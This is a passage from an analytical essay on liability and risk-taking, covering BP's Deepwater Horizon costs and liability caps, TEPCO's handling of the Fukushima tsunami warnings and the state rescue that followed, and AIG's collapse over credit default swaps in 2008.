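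Many economic claims were easy to bring because the spill had a single visible source and BP faced strict liability. BP's 2012 settlement with businesses let some of them qualify based on patterns in their revenue, without individually proving that the spill had caused their losses. BP later objected to paying such claims and lost in court. But courts dismissed most lawsuits by cleanup workers who blamed oil or chemical dispersants for their illnesses, often because the workers lacked scientific evidence of causation.

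BP had promised to cover its main contractors for claims over pollution from the well. In 2012 Barbier held BP to that promise for compensatory damages, even if a contractor had been grossly negligent, but not for punitive damages or federal civil penalties. Transocean also invoked an 1851 law that can limit a shipowner's liability to the value of the vessel after the accident, which it put at about $27 million. *BP and the Deepwater Horizon Disaster of 2010* (Ingersoll, Locke and Reavis, 2012) puts the rig's value before the accident at $560 million, the amount Transocean had insured it for. Barbier refused to apply the limit. Transocean paid $1.4 billion in federal civil and criminal penalties, and Halliburton agreed to pay private claimants about $1.1 billion.

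The minority partners had owned 35% of the well but covered less than a tenth of BP's bill. They paid BP $5.1 billion, of which Anadarko contributed $4 billion.

BP mostly insured itself, through a subsidiary that covered up to $700 million per event. This avoided the moral hazard of an outside policy, but it meant that no outside insurer with much money at stake had examined the well. BP tried to claim on Transocean's $750 million of liability insurance, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled against it in 2015.

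BP had a financial reason not to measure the flow well even after the spill began. The Clean Water Act sets penalties per barrel, which at that time were up to $4,300 for gross negligence. Early official estimates put the flow at 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day, but the final estimate was 53,000 to 62,000. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates. For the penalty, Judge Barbier used a total of 3.19 million barrels, about a million fewer than the government had argued for, which lowered the maximum penalty by more than $4 billion.

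### What BP paid, and what the spill cost

In July 2016 BP put its total cost at $61.6 billion before tax. Later claims raised this to about $65 billion by early 2018.

| Part of BP's bill | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Stopping the spill and cleaning up | $14 billion |
| Natural resources, under the 2016 settlement with the US and five Gulf states | up to $8.8 billion |
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
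| Economic losses of the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Local governments | up to $1 billion |
| Other federal claims | $0.6 billion |
| Criminal case and securities settlement | $4.5 billion |
| Remainder, mostly claims by businesses and individuals | over $20 billion |

In 2016, BP put the after-tax cost of the spill at $44.0 billion, which was $17.6 billion below the pre-tax cost because of lower tax payments. The Clean Water Act penalty was not deductible, but BP could deduct most of the rest of its settlement with the governments. This moved part of the loss to taxpayers without necessarily making BP less careful. If a company can deduct safety spending and damages at the same rate, tax reduces both by the same proportion, so the safety budget that minimizes its total cost does not change.

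Independent estimates cover different parts of the harm. Economists led by Richard Bishop surveyed American households about what they would pay to prevent a similar spill, and in 2017 valued the damage to natural resources at $17.2 billion, about twice what BP paid for such damage. BP's payment was based on the cost of restoration projects, so the two figures need not match. Early forecasts put losses at $8.7 billion over seven years for Gulf fisheries and $7.6 billion to $22.7 billion over up to three years for tourism.

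With the $14 billion cleanup, the total is roughly $48 billion to $63 billion. The categories overlap, the forecasts predate most of the recovery, and the total excludes the deaths and any lasting illness. It is still close enough to BP's bill to suggest that BP, its partners and the tax system covered most of the measurable harm, while the public's loss of wildlife and habitat was the least fully compensated.

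### A small operator drilling the same well

If a company worth $1 billion had held the lease alone, it would have run out of money six weeks before the well was capped, since BP had spent about $990 million on the response by June 1, 2010. A federal fund financed by an oil tax could then have paid up to $1 billion per spill. Victims and taxpayers would have faced nearly all the rest of the roughly $60 billion bill.

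The ten-hour delay would also have been harder for the small company to justify. To be worth $420,000, it would have to lower the chance of disaster by about 1 in 2,400. An average well's total risk is only about 1 in 3,754, so the company would lose money even if the delay made the well perfectly safe.

A rich partner would change the result, since the Oil Pollution Act also makes other leaseholders liable, but the law does not require an operator to have such a partner. IADC's *Managing Financial Liability*, which includes the National Commission's findings, says there is "little assurance" that a company causing a future spill could pay for the damage, and calls the $75 million cap "totally inadequate".

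### The cap and the guarantees since 2010

The House of Representatives voted in July 2010 to remove the cap, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Since then regulators have adjusted the cap only for inflation. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014), one of the agencies that replaced MMS, raised it from $75 million to $133.65 million, effective January 2015. This was the first increase since 1990, and inflation had by then reduced the cap's real value by about 44%.

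A second adjustment brought the cap to $137.66 million, the most the agency could allow without a new law, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Increase needed to keep pace with inflation*. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) then raised the cap to $167.8 million, about 0.3% of BP's bill, from May 15, 2023.

The federal rule *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Offshore Facilities* also requires operators in federal waters to prove in advance that they can pay for a spill. The required amount is generally between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the operator's worst-case spill. The top figure is about 1/400 of BP's bill. In May 2026 the Bureau sought comments on how companies supply this proof. PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Firms Must Update Spill Cleanup Financial Proofs* (2026) summarizes the notice, which clarifies that a guarantor is liable only for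 spills that occur while its guarantee is in force.

A separate 2024 rule required offshore companies to provide an estimated $6.9 billion in extra guarantees to cover plugging old wells and removing platforms, not spills. The Interior Department announced in 2025 that it would revise the rule.

The department has also undone part of its reorganization of MMS, which had put the officials who manage leases and those who enforce safety in separate bureaus. It reunited the two bureaus in July 2026 over objections from Democrats and environmentalists (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

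### Why BP still took the risk

Liability gave BP about as much reason to be careful as it can give a company. BP had already paid at least $1.6 billion in claims over a 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City that killed 15 workers. The National Commission still traced the blowout to management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and described an industry with a false sense of security. The industry's investment in safety and containment had not kept pace with its move into deeper water.

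This is consistent with a solvent firm underestimating the hazard, an error that a larger financial stake may do nothing to correct. The engineers knew that installing the centralizers would take ten hours, but they had no reliable figure for how much safer the well would be. A delay would also count against the team immediately, while a blowout would probably never happen.

Someone had to test the equipment under realistic conditions to learn that a buckled pipe could defeat the blowout preventer, or that BP's response plan would fail. Raising the liability cap would not have given BP that information. The industry could have afforded a system for containing deepwater blowouts before Macondo. Three months after the explosion, Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced a joint company to build one, with an initial commitment of $1 billion.

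Macondo shows that a company can have the money to pay for an accident, end up paying most of the bill, and still make choices that cost far more than they saved. One accident cannot show that liability has no effect, because there is no record of the blowouts that companies prevented for fear of the bill.

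## Fukushima: unlimited liability and a state rescue

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid. About 50 minutes later a tsunami up to about 15 metres high flooded the site and left most of the reactors without emergency power. Three reactors melted down for lack of cooling, and the radiation forced about 150,000 people to leave their homes. More than 22,600 were still living elsewhere in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

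The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was Japan's largest power company. It faced strict liability with no cap, but the harm was several times what the company was worth.

### The 15.7-metre estimate

TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from a Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port in 1960. It cut a 35-metre coastal bluff down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, partly to make it cheaper to pump in seawater for cooling. In 2002 TEPCO applied a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and raised the design height to 5.7 metres.

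In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government research office, published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, which runs along the Pacific coast. The office concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a type that causes unusually large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any one stretch. The nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at the plant. TEPCO's staff objected, and NISA dropped the request.

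Parliament's independent commission (NAIIC) and the government's own investigation committee (ICANPS) each traced what happened next, and evidence in later trials added detail. NAIIC published the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012.

In 2006 new seismic guidelines required power companies to recheck their plants. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary took the model of an 1896 earthquake that had devastated the coast farther north and moved it to the sea off Fukushima, as the 2002 assessment implied. It calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Staff presented the result that June to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. A breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build.

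On July 31, 2008, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment first. TEPCO would build defences if the society confirmed the assessment, and would use the old method in the meantime. The study was due to end in March 2012. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

TEPCO treated the estimate as unconfirmed but never declared it wrong, so it could keep the 5.7-metre figure without showing that 5.7 metres was safe. The study led to no cheaper protection in the meantime, such as watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground. The society's tsunami panel, which would decide when the science was settled, was not fully independent because many of its members worked for power companies.

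By the 2002 assessment's figures, nearly four years of study meant accepting a further chance of about 0.7% of an earthquake off Fukushima. For comparison, regulators usually want the yearly chance of a meltdown to be below 1 in 10,000.

### The defence's case for waiting

The executives' lawyers had substantial arguments. The 2002 assessment came from earthquake scientists who disagreed among themselves, and the research office later gave its estimates of location and probability a confidence grade of C on a scale from A to D. Historical records showed no earthquake of this type off Fukushima in about 400 years. The Cabinet Office's disaster council left such an earthquake out of its tsunami planning in 2006.

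The real earthquake also released far more energy than the predicted one, and its largest wave reached the plant from the east, whereas the 2008 calculation had put the greatest height on the southern side. The breakwater would have taken four years, so it would probably not have been ready by March 2011 even if Muto had approved it immediately.

The low confidence grade meant that the danger might have been higher than 6% as well as lower. TEPCO had a second warning, based on sand that a tsunami in 869 had left far inland. From that evidence it calculated a tsunami height of about 9 metres, below the reactor buildings but well above the seawater pumps, which stood 4 metres above the sea. Japan's courts have accepted parts of the executives' defence and rejected others.

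### The 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage

The 1961 Act makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for the damage an accident causes. Mondaq describes the operator's liability as exclusive, absolute and unlimited. "Exclusive" means victims can claim only against the operator, not against the companies that designed or built the reactors. The Act makes an exception for a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character, but the government decided that the 2011 tsunami did not qualify.

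The operator must also arrange ¥120 billion of financial security for each site. Private insurers in this market do not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so operators pay the state a fee to cover them. The ¥120 billion is less than 1% of what TEPCO now expects to pay in compensation.

Above that sum, the Act lets the state help an operator pay if necessary, with parliament's approval. It does not specify an amount or who should repay the money. Before 2011, an investor could therefore expect a rescue without knowing its terms, a situation Trout calls a charity hazard.

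### The bill so far

Japan has two sets of official cost figures. The economy ministry (METI) forecast the final cost of compensation and cleanup in *東電の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023). TEPCO's figures include only what it can estimate now. They appear in a Board of Audit review, which is summarized in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026).

| Category | Government forecast | Estimated so far, 2026 |
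|---|---|---|
| Compensation to evacuees, businesses and others | ¥9.2 trillion | ¥8.46 trillion |
| Decontaminating land | ¥4.0 trillion | ¥3.76 trillion |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | ¥1.55 trillion |
| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8 trillion | at least ¥5.83 trillion |
| Total | ¥23.4 trillion | at least ¥19.6 trillion |

At ¥145 to the dollar, ¥23.4 trillion is about $160 billion, or two and a half times BP's bill for Deepwater Horizon. The state also pays directly to decontaminate the worst-hit areas, and the table excludes that spending.

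Both totals will probably grow. TEPCO's compensation estimate rose from ¥12.3 trillion in August 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in March 2026, and the auditors expect further increases. The ¥8 trillion figure for decommissioning dates from 2016, and the auditors warn that the work could cost considerably more than planned (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*). Just preparing to remove the melted fuel on a large scale will take 12 to 15 years, according to the company's recovery plan (NDF and TEPCO 2026, *第五次総合特別事業計画*).

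### Who repays the rescue

In 2011 Japan's parliament created a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF), to keep TEPCO able to pay. The state gives NDF special bonds, up to a limit of ¥15.4 trillion, which NDF cashes as TEPCO needs money. TEPCO records the money it receives from NDF as income, not a loan, which keeps it from becoming insolvent on paper.

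By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation, using ¥11.5 trillion from the state. NDF had returned ¥3.6 trillion to the treasury. Several groups provide the money to repay the rest.

| Source of repayment | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| General contributions | ¥194.6 billion a year, of which TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion | All nuclear operators and, through their bills, electricity customers |
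| Special contributions | ¥0 to ¥230 billion a year since 2022 | TEPCO alone |
| Sale of NDF's TEPCO shares | ¥4 trillion planned, ¥1.05 trillion at recent prices | The public, as the main owner |
| State funds for soil storage | Part of the ¥2.2 trillion storage cost | Taxpayers |
| Interest on the state's borrowing | ¥50.8 billion so far | Taxpayers |

Other companies pay almost two thirds of the general contributions, although they did not cause the accident. Since 2020, power grid charges have included part of the cost, so households help to pay even if their supplier has no reactors.

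The auditors calculated that the state would recover its money by the 2050 financial year if TEPCO's contributions and share price rise as planned, and by 2065 if they stay where they are. TEPCO's own contributions would make up about a third of the ¥15.4 trillion in the first case and 37% in the second. Neither figure includes interest, which would reach about ¥102 billion a year at March 2026 rates.

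TEPCO's special contribution depends on its finances, and NDF did not require one in 2022 because the company was making a loss. This protects TEPCO's ability to keep paying victims, but it also makes the debt work like a tax on good years. TEPCO has had few good years recently. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reports a loss of ¥454.2 billion in the year to March 2026, after more than ¥900 billion in decommissioning charges.

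TEPCO's shareholders lost heavily but did not lose everything. The shares fell by more than 90% in three months, and in 2012 NDF bought just over half the votes for ¥1 trillion. In the year to March 2026, the average share price was ¥615, about 29% of the price before the accident. The banks and bondholders did not have to write off their loans, even though TEPCO could not have paid its victims without the rescue.

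### Ramseyer's explanation

The legal scholar Ramseyer argues in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* that TEPCO built as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Companies in most industries rarely risk damages too large to pay, but nuclear power companies routinely do. He also argues that the accident was not improbable, since huge earthquakes and tsunamis hit this coast every century. He thinks government ownership would not help, because voters and politicians in rich democracies neglect the risk in the same way.

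He is right about the size of the mismatch. Before the accident, TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion, roughly 15% of the forecast cost. In the $20 billion example, a firm with a stake that small cuts its safety budget by more than four fifths.

The argument is weaker on the probability of a great tsunami at the plant. Ramseyer gives the tsunami's height as 38 metres, but the water reached that height farther north. Some part of the long coast suffers a great tsunami every century, but that does not establish how likely one is at a single plant.

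Suppose that when TEPCO made its 2008 decision, it had believed the 6% figure and thought that a breakwater would certainly prevent the disaster. Ignoring interest, the expected loss over 30 years would have been about ¥200 billion for the owners (6% of ¥3.4 trillion) and about ¥1.4 trillion for everyone, owners included (6% of ¥23.4 trillion). A breakwater costing tens of billions of yen would have been a good investment even for owners who ignored the harm above their own stake, so on these numbers limited liability cannot explain the delay.

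The owners' limited share of the harm could explain the delay if the true cost of acting was between ¥200 billion and ¥1.4 trillion. In that range, owners who would bear 15% of the harm would rather wait, but they would act if they had to bear all of it. TEPCO had reason to fear such a cost, because admitting the danger might have led the authorities to close the Fukushima plant until the breakwater was finished. Its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had shut down after an earthquake in 2007, causing the company's first annual loss in 28 years.

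The argument fits the original choice of site less well. When TEPCO levelled the bluff in the 1960s, nobody had produced an estimate like the one of 2008, so TEPCO had no known large loss to ignore. A smaller company, Tohoku Electric, built its Onagawa plant on the same coast under the same 1961 Act. It put the main site at almost 15 metres, and the reactors shut down safely in 2011 although the plant was closer to the earthquake. Limited assets weakened both companies' incentive to take care, so they don't by themselves explain why only TEPCO built low.

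Ramseyer (2020) argues in *Nuclear Reactors in Japan* that Japanese communities with reactors applied for them because they wanted the money. That helps explain why a plant was in a particular town, but not its height above the sea.

### Capture and overconfidence

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it should control. The National Diet of Japan's investigation commission (NAIIC) concluded that the accident was "clearly 'manmade'" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. One of those regulators, NISA, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. According to NAIIC, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but NISA did not order a remedy.

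The commission also found that TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they could weaken its position in lawsuits. This is an odd motive for a company under strict liability, which is liable regardless of fault, but litigants could still use a new rule to challenge a reactor's licence or the conduct of individual managers. Regulatory capture explains why nobody forced TEPCO to act, and is compatible with Ramseyer's account of TEPCO's own reluctance.

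The third explanation is that the managers sincerely thought a 15-metre wave would not come. Masao Yoshida, who ran the department that handled the 2008 estimate and went along with the delay, became manager of Fukushima Daiichi in 2010 and was there when the wave arrived. It is hard to believe he would have worked there if he had thought the danger was real. The managers also had a motive for optimism, since building a breakwater would have added an expense during their tenure and meant admitting that the plant had been unsafe for decades.

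Overconfidence probably explains most of the delay from 2008, while limited liability reduced the owners' losses from the mistake and a weak regulator failed to correct it. The evidence is not enough to determine precisely how much each factor contributed. If overconfidence was the main cause, requiring TEPCO to hold more capital would have changed little, but a regulator that insisted on temporary protection during the study might have prevented much of the damage.

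### The lawsuits

Evacuees can win against TEPCO without proving fault, but claims against the state and the executives require proof of fault. *判決概要⑤（R6.1.26東京高裁判決）* (2026), a case summary from the science ministry (MEXT), describes the standard evacuee lawsuit. The claim against TEPCO rests on the 1961 Act or on ordinary negligence, and the claim against the state rests on its failure to use its regulatory powers.

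In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to one, that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered defences, TEPCO would have built a seawall to fit the 2008 estimate, and the larger wave of 2011 would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought the minister could also have required waterproof buildings. Under the majority's reasoning, a regulator that ignores a warning escapes liability if its likely response would have been too weak to prevent the accident. The Tokyo High Court followed the ruling in January 2024 and, according to the Ministry of Justice summary, found the state not liable whether or not the 2002 assessment had made the wave foreseeable.

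On January 22, 2026, the Supreme Court made that judgment and seven other high court rulings final. The eight cases had about 1,900 plaintiffs, according to MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). Other evacuees have settled with TEPCO, as The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports.

Recent court awards against TEPCO have been small. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court awarded about ¥90 million to some of 221 evacuees who sought ¥2.9 billion, and rejected their claim against the state (张 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). In October the Tokyo District Court awarded ¥63 million to 212 residents, about ¥300,000 each, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026). Courts generally award only what exceeds the sums TEPCO has already paid, so these figures do not show the evacuees' total compensation.

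The criminal case began only after a citizens' panel overruled prosecutors who had declined to bring it. Former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, faced negligence charges over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and a higher court upheld the verdicts in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024. The Supreme Court left the other two acquittals in place on March 5, 2025, finding that the 2002 assessment had not shown a realistic possibility of a wave higher than the site. In the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, criminal law professor 前田 (2025) considered this the expected result under earlier negligence cases.

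The shareholders' suit came closest to making individuals pay. Shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13.32 trillion, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The court considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to act on. It found that waterproofing the main buildings and equipment rooms could have prevented the meltdowns. The work would have taken about two years, so the executives could have finished it in time.

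No executive could pay an award of ¥13 trillion, so the size of the award added little deterrence. The threat of losing everything he owns may still affect a manager more than the threat of a lower share price.

On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award and, according to the full judgment from the Courts of Japan, rejected the shareholders' request to raise it to ¥23.4 trillion. The judges held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate action (MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis, this reasoning would excuse any neglect of safety (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders planned to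 appeal to the Supreme Court, which had not announced a ruling by early December 2026.

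## Credit derivatives in 2008: promises without reserves

In the mid-2000s, American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance company by stock market value. One of its units sold promises to cover other companies' losses and kept almost no money in reserve to pay those losses. In September 2008 AIG was days away from running out of cash, and the US government began a rescue that eventually made up to $182.3 billion available.

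### Credit default swaps and collateralized debt obligations

A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a bond. A bank that owns $100 million of bonds pays the seller of the swap a yearly fee. If the bonds default, the seller pays the bank the difference between $100 million and what the bonds are still worth. As McDonald and Paulson (2015) explain in *AIG in Hindsight*, the seller is in the same position as someone who borrowed $100 million to buy the bonds. It earns steady income in good times and bears the loss in a default, but the $100 million does not appear on its balance sheet.

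A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. In a $100 million pool, the junior tranche might absorb the first $6 million of losses, the next tranche another $6 million, and the senior tranche only what is left. The senior tranche can be much safer than the loans behind it, as long as the loans don't fail together.

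Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) to investigate the crisis. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes how banks applied this idea twice. They pooled thousands of mortgages, many of them subprime (loans to people with weak credit records), and sold tranches of each pool. The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks combined those from many pools and divided them into new tranches. Rating agencies rated about 80% of the new tranches AAA, their highest grade. Bankers called the top tranche "super-senior" because it would lose money only after the tranches below it, including other AAA ones, had lost everything.

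### The swaps that AIG sold

AIG Financial Products, a unit based in Connecticut with a large London operation, sold swaps guaranteed by its parent. The parent had an AAA rating until 2005, and buyers did not ask for collateral up front.

By the end of 2007 the unit had sold protection on $527 billion of debt. About $379 billion of this covered corporate loans and prime mortgages, mostly for European banks that wanted to hold less capital. Those swaps lost only 0.1% of their face value in 2008. The dangerous part was $78 billion of protection on CDOs backed by mixed assets, including many subprime mortgages.

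AIG charged about 0.12% of face value a year for such protection, according to the FCIC, or some $94 million a year on $78 billion. It eventually lost more than $30 billion on these swaps, or more than 300 years of these fees.

An ordinary insurer must set aside reserves when it sells a policy. AIG did not have to when it sold swaps, because they were not regulated as insurance, and it made no provision for a fall in the value of the CDOs. Its model indicated with 99.85% confidence that the safest tranches would cause no actual loss. AIG also had no offsetting position that would gain if house prices fell. The London operation's bonus pool was 30% of new earnings, so the staff collected their share of the fees long before anyone could know whether the swaps were safe.

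The unit decided in December 2005 to stop selling protection on CDOs, but it still had about $80 billion of commitments. Its exposure became riskier even without new sales, because the managers of some CDOs could replace old mortgages with worse ones from 2006 and 2007.

### How a small error ruins a top-rated tranche

In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) show that slicing loans twice magnifies small errors. A simple example builds on theirs, and its first step appears in Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* (2010). It uses 100 mortgages. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 5% chance of defaulting over ten years. For now, defaults are assumed to be independent, so one default does not change the probability of another.

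The bank sells 100 claims of $1 each. The first claim fails if any mortgage defaults, the second if at least two do, and the tenth if at least ten do. The tenth claim has a 2.8% chance of failing.

Now the bank buys the tenth claim from each of 100 separate pools and slices this second pool in the same way. The tenth claim on the second pool fails only if at least ten of the claims in it fail, which has a 0.05% chance, or about 1 in 1,800. On the rating agency Fitch's scale, an AAA bond had a 0.19% chance of default over ten years, so the new claim qualifies for the top rating.

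If the true default rate is 6% instead of 5%, the tenth claim fails 7.7% of the time on a single pool and 25% of the time on the second pool.

Misjudging correlation does similar damage even when the estimated average default rate is right. Suppose that in nine decades out of ten, 4% of mortgages default, and in the tenth decade house prices fall everywhere and 14% default. The average is still 5%. But in the bad decade about 91% of the tenth claims fail, so the claim on the second pool is almost certain to fail too.

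| True state of the mortgages | Tenth claim on one pool fails | Tenth claim on the second pool fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default, independently | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6% default, independently | 7.7% | 25% |
| 5% default on average, with one bad decade in ten | 9.7% | 10% |

On Fitch's scale, a 10% chance of default is just below investment grade, and a 25% chance is well into junk. Knight's champagne producer could treat breakage as a cost because his bottles burst independently of one another. The owner of the claim on the second pool has in effect bet that there will be no bad decade, and adding more mortgages to the pools does not reduce that risk.

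Coval and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation with 40 pools of 100 bonds each, partial repayment after default, and a default correlation of 0.20. They built a second-layer CDO from the middle tranches and rated its middle tranche AAA. When they raised the bonds' default rate from 5% to 7.5%, the rating fell to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected value. Raising the correlation to 0.40 instead lowered the rating from AAA to B+, which is junk.

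The top tranche, which most closely matched what AIG insured, was sturdier. It kept its AAA rating at a 10% default rate but fell to B- at 12.5%, so an analyst who tested only moderate errors would have judged it safe.

### The correlations that nobody had measured

Subprime lending grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history for estimating how often these loans would fail together. Gary Witt, a former manager at the rating agency Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency had no good model of the correlations between mortgage securities and "made them up" by asking its analysts. In 2005 it switched to estimates based on a period when house prices were rising. The new estimates implied that two mortgage securities were less correlated than two securities backed by credit cards or car loans.

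Witt had proposed checking the assumptions against the securities inside a few CDOs. His superiors approved, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed. In late 2008 Moody's adopted correlations two to three times as high as before. Fitch assumed in its model that house prices would keep rising. Coval and colleagues recount that when Fitch's staff were asked in March 2007 what would happen if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, they replied that the models "would break down completely".

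### The collateral calls that AIG's models left out

AIG could lose money on a swap before any mortgage security defaulted. Many of its contracts required it to hand over cash, called collateral, if the market value of the insured CDO fell far enough. Goldman Sachs, for example, had $17.1 billion of protection from AIG and could demand collateral once the value fell by 4%. This threshold depended on AIG's credit rating, so a downgrade could make AIG owe more cash at once.

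The models that the economist Gary Gorton built for AIG estimated the likelihood of default but did not attempt to measure future collateral calls or write-downs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation quoted in Salmon's *How AIG Failed*. AIG's regulated competitors, the specialist bond insurers MBIA and Ambac, did not face collateral calls because insurance rules forbade them to pay out before an actual loss.

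On September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. Demands for collateral on the CDO swaps rose by $8.6 billion in one day.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had paid |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion |
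| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion |

Joseph Cassano, who had run Financial Products, said few if any of the swaps would have produced real losses if the government had not ended them early, according to Insurance Times' *Ex-AIG FP boss would have got taxpayer a better deal*. He was partly right. In late 2008 the insured CDOs were worth about 47% of face value, but by October 2014 their holders had written off only 12% of the original principal. But 59% of the securities had suffered write-downs, and McDonald and Paulson expected more, so the CDOs were not as safe as he had claimed. Whatever the eventual losses, AIG had agreed to pay when prices fell, and it needed the cash in 2008.

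In addition to its losses on the swaps, AIG lost about $21 billion on securities lending. Its life insurance companies had lent out their bonds in exchange for cash, and AIG had put 65% of that cash into securities sensitive to house prices. When the borrowers wanted their cash back, AIG had to sell those securities at a loss or find the money elsewhere. Without the rescue, eight of its eleven largest US life insurers would have had negative capital.

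### Neglected risks

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) argues that a crisis like this can happen without anyone planning to shift losses onto others. Investors want safe income and overlook certain unlikely events. Banks then design securities that look safe because buyers overlook those events. In the mortgage example, such a security pays in full unless there is a bad decade.

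Buyers ignore the possibility of a bad decade, so they pay too much for the new securities and banks issue too many of them. When bad news makes buyers consider that possibility, they rush back to traditional safe assets. The excess volume of new securities makes the market fragile even if nobody has borrowed to invest.

Some evidence fits this account well. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept super-senior tranches of their own CDOs and lost heavily on them. The FCIC also found that bank supervisors left mortgage CDOs out of their warnings about complex financial products because they considered the risks well understood. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, reviewed the swaps in July 2007 and judged their risk too small to measure. Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral from AIG a week later.

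But some people saw the danger. In December 2006 a manager at one rating agency hoped in an email that colleagues would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell. AIG Financial Products saw enough risk to stop selling protection on CDOs, but it did not hedge what it had already sold. Buyers and supervisors probably accepted the price of these securities because they overlooked the risk. People paid by yearly volume also benefited from overlooking it, since investigating would have reduced their income.

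### How the loss left AIG

AIG had about $1 trillion of assets but only $96 billion of equity, and its property exposure, including the swaps, was almost four times its equity. Most of its cash was in insurance subsidiaries, whose regulators restricted transfers to the parent. This separation protected policyholders but left the banks that had bought swaps exposed. By the second week of September 2008 the parent had about $9 billion in cash, according to the chapter on the rescue in the FCIC's *September 2008*.

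The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 also removed a safeguard by exempting most privately negotiated swaps from regulation and barring state insurance regulators from supervising them. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011) reports the commission's conclusion that under insurance rules AIG would have needed adequate reserves and could not have agreed to post collateral. The ban on posting collateral would have prevented the sudden demands for cash. But reserve rules do little good when regulators and firms both underestimate the loss, and MBIA and Ambac lost heavily on CDOs even though they were under insurance regulation.

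The banks that bought swaps from AIG had moved their risk to a seller that could not pay. If AIG had gone bankrupt on September 16, they could have kept the collateral they already held but would have been ordinary creditors for the $11.4 billion they were still owed. For the six banks owed the most, the shortfall was at most 8% of their equity. But McDonald and Paulson calculate that these banks would have had to sell $312 billion of assets to restore their balance sheets, which could have pushed prices down for everyone.

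The rescue of AIG spared the banks any loss on the swaps. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York created a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the CDOs from the banks, which agreed in exchange to end the swaps. The banks received $26.8 billion for the CDOs and kept $35 billion of collateral, together about the full face value. McDonald and Paulson argue that only the $17.7 billion of collateral that AIG paid after the rescue clearly counts as help to the banks, since $26.8 billion was a fair market price. The banks still learned that they could buy protection from an undercapitalized seller and get all their money.

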